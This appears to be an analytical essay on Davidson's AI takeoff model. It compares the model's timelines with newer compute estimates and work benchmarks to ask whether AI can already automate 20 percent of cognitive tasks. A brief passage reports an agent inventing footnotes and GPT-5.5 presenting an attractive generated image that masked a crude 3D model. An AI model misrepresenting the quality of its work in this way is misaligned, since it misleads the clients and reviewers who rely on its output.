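Davidson adjusted the simulation's results by eye. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than one year and lengthened takeoff by about 30 percent in general.

| Percentile | All cognitive tasks, simulation | All cognitive tasks, Davidson | AI research, simulation | AI research, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |
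| 20 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80 | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90 | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

The median hardly changes because the adjustments largely offset each other. Lengthening takeoff by 30 percent would raise the median from 2.9 to 3.8 years, but the extra probability of a very short takeoff lowers it to a little over three. Davidson gave a 3 percent chance that AI would go from 20 percent to full automation in about five weeks.

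The extra probability of a short takeoff comes mostly from sudden jumps in ability, which the simulations leave out. In the model, abilities rise continuously with effective compute, so takeoff can be very short only if the gap is narrow or developers cross it quickly. But a single discovery could carry AI across a wide gap. Davidson found the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing but did not rule one out. The reviewer, who thought new algorithms could well bring AGI within the decade, gave this possibility more weight.

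The longer takeoff allows for delays in using AI in research and in moving people to other work, and for the effort of gathering data. Davidson did not allow for governments or companies holding back AI for more than about six months out of fear of a catastrophe.

### Delays in using AI

The model leaves out the time firms take to adopt AI. Adoption delays would postpone AI's early help with research and therefore AGI, although takeoff could look faster if the delays shrank as AI improved.

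Davidson expected a short delay between AI being able to do a task and being used for it in AI research and chip production, and a much longer delay elsewhere. If AI remained under human control, he thought its use would take around ten years to grow from 20 percent of the economy's tasks to more than 95 percent, compared with about three years for its abilities.

Long delays make it less reassuring that the model predicts AI will add $10 trillion a year to world output well before any system can overpower humanity, which would give governments time to react. Davidson thought the gap would be many years shorter than the model predicts, and might even be negative, in which case dangerous abilities would exist before the economic statistics showed much.

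### Arguments for later dates

In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, Kannegieter gave five independent arguments for later dates than Davidson's median. The argument about technology disputes that the methods of 2020 could have achieved full automation with more compute. Deep learning relies on correlations in its training data, so Kannegieter expected it to fail in situations that the data do not cover. Internet data leave out much of what workers need to know, because correct answers for some tasks are expensive to produce, there are too many unusual cases to record, and experts often never write down how they do their jobs. Kannegieter thought researchers would eventually solve these problems, but only through breakthroughs that could take long enough to delay the forecast dates.

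Reinforcement learning has since weakened this argument for programming and mathematics, but it has done so less for work such as management, where computers cannot check the answers. If Kannegieter is right about that work, AI could do a large share of cognitive tasks roughly on schedule and then take much longer to do the rest.

Davidson considered another reason to doubt a short takeoff, which is that machines took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, Go and checkers, according to the research group AI Impacts. Anyone who forecasts that AI will cross the human range in most paid work in under ten years needs to explain the difference. He suggested that progress in those games was slow because researchers used older methods and spent little, with no help from AI. The range of skill among players who earn money from a game is also narrower than the range from beginner to champion.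 But he also thought the games might show that the gap is at the high end of his estimates, and he called the topic very important for further research.

By contrast, a simple model that treats intelligence as a single quantity implies that takeoff would last only six months to two years. Davidson gave this model less weight because AI's abilities are so uneven.

### Testing the model against events

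The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* complained that nobody had tested the model on past data. He suggested starting it in 2012 and comparing its predictions with the next ten years of progress, though he admitted that a good match would prove little because Davidson had chosen the parameters using data from those years. He also asked for early, surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. He compared the project to trying to forecast the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but he thought such a forecast would still be worthwhile as a baseline to measure events against.

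The model's prediction for the growth of effective compute can already be checked, and it was far too low. At the original model's pace of about 2.5-fold a year, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 becomes about 10²⁶ by 2026. The estimate based on later data is about 3 × 10²⁸, which is 2.4 OOMs higher, or six years of progress at the model's pace. Some of the gap may be an error in measuring software, but a 250-fold error is unlikely.

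Wake-up, when investors recognise AI's potential, also comes too late in the model. It happens in 2036 in the median run. When Alexander reviewed the model in 2023, he thought even the best-guess run's date of about 2034 was far too late. Both errors delay the simulated dates, so they support dates earlier than 2043 if the training requirement is right. They are weaker evidence about takeoff duration, because early spending leaves less room for growth later.

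### How the 2043 median compares with newer forecasts

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists several forecasts based on computation, with dates ranging from 2010 to 2050. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both expected it in the late 2020s. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050. Most of these forecasters compared computers with the human brain, so the spread comes largely from how they made the comparison and what they assumed about growth.

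METR's median of late 2032 is for AI that automates 99 percent of AI research, while the 2043 median is for all cognitive work in the economy. The closest figure in Epoch's table is 2042.9, for automating all AI research. METR's date is ten years earlier than that and falls at about the 20th percentile of Davidson's runs. It is also slightly earlier than 2033.7, the whole-economy median with the lower training requirement. The last 1 percent of research, which METR's forecast leaves out, could account for part of the ten-year gap.

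Faster growth in effective compute could explain most of the rest. From 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2026, a developer has 7.5 OOMs left to reach 10³⁶. At the 12-fold annual growth that *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* estimates, this takes seven years, so training runs would reach Davidson's own requirement in 2033 or 2034 without any help from AI. But growth probably won't stay that fast for so long. Physical compute accounts for about fourfold of the annual growth, and seven more years at that rate would require a run of roughly 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, around 16,000 times the largest in 2026. Limits on chip production or delays in moving data between chips could prevent that. Help from AI would speed up growth by making software and chips improve faster.

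Davidson's later work gives little reason to change the dates. In 2025, he and Houlden estimated the returns to software research at 1.2, close to the 1.25 he used in 2023.

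## Whether AI could already automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks

In the median run of the Full Takeoff Model, AI becomes able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks in 2038. Compute and algorithms have improved much faster than the model assumed, so AI may have reached that point already. Scores on several tests rose sharply during 2026, so the evidence for late 2026 differs from the evidence for the end of 2025.

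A task counts towards the 20 percent if firms could hand it to AI after less than a year of profitable changes to their workflows, even if no firm has done so. For example, if AI could write a hospital's discharge letters but the hospital doesn't use it, that task still counts. Davidson's rough estimate is that 20 percent of cognitive work is worth about $10 trillion a year, and 1 percent about $500 billion.

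AI could not automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks through programming alone. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000. Together these engineers earn about $230 billion a year, less than half of 1 percent of the value of the world's cognitive work. Even if programmers elsewhere earn several times as much in total, most of the 20 percent would have to come from other work.

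### Placing recent training runs on the model's scale

In the model, whether AI could already automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks depends on the effective compute of the largest training run. A generous assumption is that the largest run at the end of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP, ten times GATE's figure for the start of that year. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, the largest run in late 2026 would use 2 × 10²⁷ physical FLOP.

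To convert these figures into 2020 FLOP, the forecaster multiplies them by the improvement in software since 2020. Davidson assumed software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, or fourfold over five years. Measurements on language models suggest growth closer to threefold a year, or 243-fold over five years. Growth of sixfold a year would give a 7,776-fold improvement over the same period. That rate is near the top of the range Gundlach and colleagues found for how fast the cost of running models was falling.

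The table shows the share of tasks that AI could perform on the model's curve. The fourth column uses Davidson's best guess, in which full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP and 20 percent takes 10³². The last column uses the lower requirement of 10³¹ that he also tested and an assumed gap of three OOMs, which puts the 20 percent threshold at 10²⁸. The gap is smaller in that column because his reasoning implies a narrower gap when the requirement is low.

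| Date | Software growth since 2020 | Effective FLOP | Share if full automation takes 10³⁶ | Share if it takes 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 2 × 10²⁷ | 0 percent | 9 percent |
| End of 2025 | 3-fold a year | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 0 percent | 45 percent |
| End of 2025 | 6-fold a year | 3.9 × 10³⁰ | 5 percent | 88 percent |
| Late 2026 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 0 percent | 21 percent |
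| Late 2026 | 3-fold a year | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 1 percent | 76 percent |
| Late 2026 | 6-fold a year | 9.3 × 10³¹ | just under 20 percent | 100 percent |

These inputs allow almost any answer. For late 2026, the middle rate gives an estimate about 50 times the 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP estimated earlier from PaLM, mostly because the new estimate counts software progress from 2020 instead of 2022 and uses a higher rate.

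Some rows conflict with what AI can visibly do. AI cannot perform all cognitive tasks, so a requirement of 10³¹ and sixfold software growth cannot both be right. With a requirement of 10³⁶ and Davidson's software rate, the curve is still at zero in late 2026. With the default settings on the model's website, AI reaches 1 percent only around 2029. The truth is probably between these extremes, and narrowing the range requires evidence about the work itself.

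### Revenue and output

When Davidson wrote his report, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Even the highest was well below the $500 billion that represents 1 percent of cognitive work, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent. The market has grown a great deal since, but in November 2026 *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, still described the first trillion dollars of AI revenue as yet to come. By the same rule, revenue of less than $1 trillion a year would put AI below 2 percent.

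This rule sets a low figure because sellers keep only part of the value of the work. If AI companies keep a tenth of it, automating the full $10 trillion of work would bring them only $1 trillion in revenue. Other revenue raises the figure, since a chipmaker, a cloud provider and an app developer may each record a sale for the same work, and some customers pay for entertainment rather than work.

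The larger problem is that revenue depends on how much AI is used, while the 20 percent threshold concerns what AI could do. If firms had used AI to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, it would be adding roughly a tenth to world output. In early 2026, Epoch AI described AI's economic effects as muted. This rules out 20 percent automation in practice, but it is weaker evidence about what firms could automate with a year's effort.

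### Work samples graded by experts

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, compares AI's work with that of experienced professionals. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Experts devised 30 tasks for each occupation, and each task takes a professional seven hours on average, according to a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to write a price quotation that meets international standards. Other experts compare the AI's version with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie.

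At the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 won 50 percent of these comparisons and tied 21 percent. The more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74 percent. These scores are the best evidence that AI could do 20 percent of cognitive work by then.

Whether a score of 71 percent makes automation profitable depends on how much work employees still have to do. If an employee has to redo 29 percent of seven-hour tasks from scratch, the rework takes an average of two hours per task, so the firm saves time only if preparing the instructions and checking the result together take less than five hours.

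GDPval supplies the instructions and files, so it does not measure the work of preparing them. It also makes checking look easier than it is, because the graders can compare the AI's work with a finished professional version, which an employee who gives a task to AI does not have.

Brand and Burnham give other reasons to expect worse results in real work. In the test, the AI gets a single prompt, cannot ask questions, and does not need to know a company's policies or history. More than half of the tasks involve web research, and about 5 percent assume a date that has now passed, so a model may find the answer to a forecasting question online. But the models might do better in software built for long tasks than they did with the web tools OpenAI provided.

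Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores would not mean full automation of these professions. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking. But Davidson's scale also counts automation of part of a job. If AI wrote the reports and people only planned and checked them, the time people used to spend writing would count towards the 20 percent. So their argument is stronger against AI doing whole jobs than against AI doing a fifth of the tasks.

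GDPval no longer distinguishes well between the strongest models. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported a gain of 6.2 points on a second version, built from long projects in consulting, finance and design. It did not give the rate at which the new models matched professionals, so the result is hard to convert into a share of work.

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, tests AI on 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each task takes an expert about two hours, and the AI has to find what it needs among irrelevant files, as an employee would. The best score was 30 percent in February 2026. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reported a score of 75.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a margin of 4.7 points. Mercor revised the benchmark between those dates, so some of the increase may come from the new version.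 Language models grade the answers against a list of required facts, and some answers might satisfy the list without being good enough for a client.

### Whole projects done without help

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on 240 freelance projects from Upwork that clients had already paid for, in areas such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. The average price was $633 and the median $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

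When the index launched in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, and Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, succeeded on 3.75 percent. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. An earlier figure of 16.1 percent covered only the first 218 projects graded. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the result would have been 14.6 percent if Fable 5 had failed all the rest. With only 240 projects, the measured rate could differ from the true rate by about five points in either direction by chance.

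Part of the increase came from better test conditions. The evaluators gave the new models up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. They also added a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. But according to Brand and Burnham, the evaluators had already extended the time limits and installed more software when they tested Opus 4.5, which reached only about 4 percent. Most of Fable 5's improvement is therefore probably a gain in ability.

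Davidson's scale counts the steps within projects, and the index understates the share of these that AI can perform because a project fails if any essential part of it fails. Suppose each project has ten equally difficult steps and AI succeeds or fails at each one independently. A success rate of 15.8 percent on whole projects then implies 83 percent on single steps, and the 2.5 percent at launch implies 69 percent. Real mistakes are not independent, and some steps are much harder than others, so these figures only illustrate how different the two measures can be.

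The index also favours work with visual or audio output, because evaluators must judge it by looking or listening, and models are weaker at such work than at writing. Another bias makes AI look better than it would in most jobs, because Scale AI left out projects that required physical work, direct contact with clients or results that take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

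Davidson weights tasks by pay, while the index counts a $200 logo and a $2,000 animation equally. This probably makes little difference to the result, because pay on these projects roughly follows the time a professional needs, and the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as that time rose, unlike in METR's software tests. The models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

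AI is not yet reliable enough for clients to accept its work without opening the files and inspecting them. The Center for AI Safety describes a case in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model it built was crude and had no textures. An AI judge also overrated the newer models, accepting 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects while people accepted 6.3 percent.

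The cost of an acceptable result depends on whether clients can predict which projects Fable 5 will complete successfully. It had a budget of up to $150 per project. If a client tried it on every project and it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. A client who knew in advance which projects would succeed would pay at most $150 for each. Firms could learn much of this within a year, but a benchmark cannot reflect that learning.

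### How much paid work the tests cover

GDPval and the RLI give very different results for AI's ability. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the tasks' content and the context they provide. Both tests also leave out most of the work people are paid for. A nurse deciding whether a patient looks worse, or a manager settling an argument in a meeting, is doing a cognitive task by Davidson's definition. AI that works through a computer can do little of this work because it cannot be in the room or see what the person sees.

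Let c be the share of cognitive pay that people earn for work done entirely on a computer, and let a be the share of that work that AI can readily perform. If AI can do nothing else, it can perform

share of cognitive tasks = c × a

The table uses three possible values of c and takes the benchmark scores as estimates of a.

| Share of cognitive pay earned on a computer | GDPval score, end of 2025 (71 percent) | RLI score, end of 2025 (3.75 percent) | RLI score, July 2026 (15.8 percent) |
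|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 18 percent | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| 40 percent | 28 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| 60 percent | 43 percent | 2 percent | 9 percent |

Neither test is a representative sample of computer work, so these figures don't estimate the true share that AI can do. GDPval probably overstates that share, a, and the index probably understates it. At the end of 2025, AI could do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks only if GDPval's score held for most computer work and computer work accounted for more than a quarter of cognitive pay. If c, computer work's share of cognitive pay, is 25 percent, AI has to do 80 percent of computer work to reach 20 percent of all cognitive tasks.

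Estimates of how much work is "exposed" to AI have the same problem. Researchers usually list the tasks in each occupation and judge whether AI could help with each one. OpenAI chose the occupations for GDPval in a related way, by asking a language model which tasks in an American government database were mainly digital and which were physical. This is a reasonable way to estimate c, but it is little help in estimating a. If AI halves the time an accountant spends on a tax return, the whole task may count as exposed even though the accountant still does half of it. Exposure estimates also ignore the cost of changing how a firm works, so they usually overstate what AI could readily automate.

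GDPx tests the work that Kan and colleagues consider most valuable for frontier models, including chip design, trading and AI research, and leaves out industries such as insurance and real estate. The best model scored 12 percent in November 2026. Because the benchmark is designed to test the limits of the strongest models, its score understates what AI can do in ordinary work. The result suggests that AI is still weak at some of the best-paid tasks, which carry extra weight on Davidson's scale.

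### Trying AI on real work

Another way to test AI is to give it jobs that someone has to finish anyway. In February 2026, a writer at Epoch AI gave AI agents three tasks from his organisation and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

The first task was to rebuild the website for GATE from the published paper and the original page. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its economic predictions were far from the real model's. The second was to write a newsletter article from survey data. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 40 comments over two rounds, and the writer still thought it would be easier to start again. The third was to copy a finished article from one website to others, which normally took him about two hours. One agent had trouble copying the text at all, and another copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

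He gave AI a 10 percent chance of managing the first and third tasks by the end of 2026, and a 5 percent chance for the second. The dates by which he gave it a 50 percent chance ranged from late 2027 for the website to late 2028 or early 2029 for the article.

These results probably understate what AI could readily automate, because the writer chose tasks he expected to be difficult and spent less than an hour on each, while Davidson's definition allows a firm a year to prepare. The results also cover only three tasks in one organisation. But the copying task shows why scores on self-contained tests can mislead. It required almost no expertise, yet the agent failed because it could not use ordinary websites reliably.

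Later models have improved, but not enough to pass a similar test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its general capabilities index. This is strong evidence against AI replacing a researcher there, but weaker evidence about whether AI could automate 20 percent of tasks, because work below an employee's standard can still save time if someone corrects it.

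### What people and firms do with AI

Usage data show which work people already give to AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with Claude by the occupational tasks they resemble. Such data may understate what AI can do, because they omit tasks that nobody has tried giving it. They can also overstate what AI can do, because a conversation about a task may cover only a small part of it. If 30 percent of an occupation's tasks appear in the data, but AI saves a tenth of the time on each, it is doing about 3 percent of the work. Counting conversations also gives more weight to frequent tasks than to well-paid ones.

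Layoffs are a narrower measure. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. If all of these jobs were American, they would be about one in 1,600 American jobs. The count misses companies that replace workers without mentioning AI, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. It is also a poor measure of how many tasks have been automated, because a firm can automate part of many jobs without dismissing anyone.

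The freelance market should respond to AI sooner than most employers, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing staff. Windfall Trust found that this market had changed little since the release of generative AI. *Work at the Frontier*, a more recent study by OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the result, did find that demand for freelance work is shifting. It also found that projects involving AI have larger budgets and require more hours, so people are apparently still doing much of the work on them. If AI could readily take over a fifth of freelance work, clients would have good reason to reduce the hours they pay for.

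Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, which suggests that an employer can automate much faster if it makes automation a priority. But Anthropic has unusual expertise and does a lot of programming, so an insurer or a school might not be able to do the same within a year.

### Whether there are enough copies

Automating these tasks also requires enough hardware to replace the people doing them. Under Davidson's best-guess settings, the hardware for a four-month training run of 10³² effective FLOP, the 20 percent threshold, could run a billion copies of the AI at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each, which is more than enough.

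If AI reached 20 percent with a much smaller training run, there might be too few copies to do the work. The run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP in the table above, which assumes threefold software growth, needs hardware that could run only about 1.2 million copies. A fifth of the world's roughly 4 billion workers is 800 million people. Replacing their 40-hour weeks would take about 190 million copies working all 168 hours. The hardware for the late 2026 run could run 15 million copies, still far too few.

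This comparison exaggerates the shortage. AI that can do a fifth of tasks probably needs less than 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and most of the world's chips are not in the largest training run. Far fewer than 800 million people do the best-paid fifth of cognitive work. Even so, AI might be able to do 20 percent of tasks before there are enough chips to automate them.

### Weighing the two answers

The argument for "yes" is that the scores come from models working with little preparation, while Davidson's definition gives firms a year to adapt. In that year, a firm could organise its files, learn which tasks AI does well and design a quick way to check the results. On this view, models that score 71 percent on GDPval are already good enough for much office work, and adoption is low mostly because firms take time to change. OpenAI comes closest to this position when it advertises GPT-6.2 as producing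 "professional outputs that match industry standards". But OpenAI is describing the quality of its own product there, not estimating what share of the economy's tasks the model could do.

The argument that AI could not yet automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks is that tests make office work look tidier than it is. The Epoch AI writer thinks that once AI does one part of a job, people find that something else holds it back, so forecasters expect jobs to disappear sooner than they will. The Center for AI Safety says that AI still falls short of professional quality on most freelance projects, though it considers progress rapid. Neither discusses Davidson's threshold directly.

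The evidence favors the view that AI could not yet automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks at the end of 2025. AI could finish only about 4 percent of freelance projects and failed at routine tasks on ordinary websites. It did well on GDPval, but tasks as self-contained as GDPval's may not make up enough of the economy. At its GDPval score, AI would reach 20 percent only if such tasks accounted for about 28 percent of all cognitive pay.

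The answer is less clear for late 2026. AI completes about four times as many freelance projects as it did a year earlier and does well on legal and financial tasks with messy files. But it still fails most whole projects, and many people are paid for judgement and contact with others that no computer test covers. A share between 5 and 15 percent fits the evidence better than 20 percent, though the evidence does not rule out the higher figure. Much of the disagreement would disappear if someone took a representative sample of jobs, gave firms a year to reorganise them around AI, and measured how much paid time this saved.

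### How the answer changes the start of takeoff

If AI could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks by the end of 2025, takeoff began about 13 years earlier than in the model's median run. Even if it still can't, takeoff may be close because effective compute grows quickly.

The table assumes that effective compute keeps growing 12-fold a year, as *Takeoff speeds update* estimates, and that the gap from 20 percent to full automation is four orders of magnitude. It leaves out any further speed-up from AI doing research.

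| AI's position | Year AI reaches 20 percent | Year AI reaches 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent at the end of 2025 | 2025 | 2029 |
| 5 percent in late 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 1 percent in late 2026 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 1 percent in late 2026, with four OOMs between 1 and 20 percent | 2030 | 2034 |

On the model's curve, 5 and 20 percent automation are 1.4 orders of magnitude apart, or 16 months of growth at this rate. The last row instead uses Davidson's own, larger estimate of the distance between 1 and 20 percent. A slowdown in the growth of physical compute would delay the later dates most.

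The answer also affects estimates of the compute requirement. A forecaster can apply Epoch's rule for discarding implausible simulations to newer evidence. Suppose software has improved threefold a year and the gap between 20 percent and full automation is four OOMs. If AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks at the end of 2025, full automation takes no more than about 1.2 × 10³³ effective FLOP, and Davidson's median of 10³⁶ was almost three OOMs too high. If AI still could not do so in late 2026, full automation takes more than about 1.5 × 10³⁴ effective FLOP, and his median may still be right.
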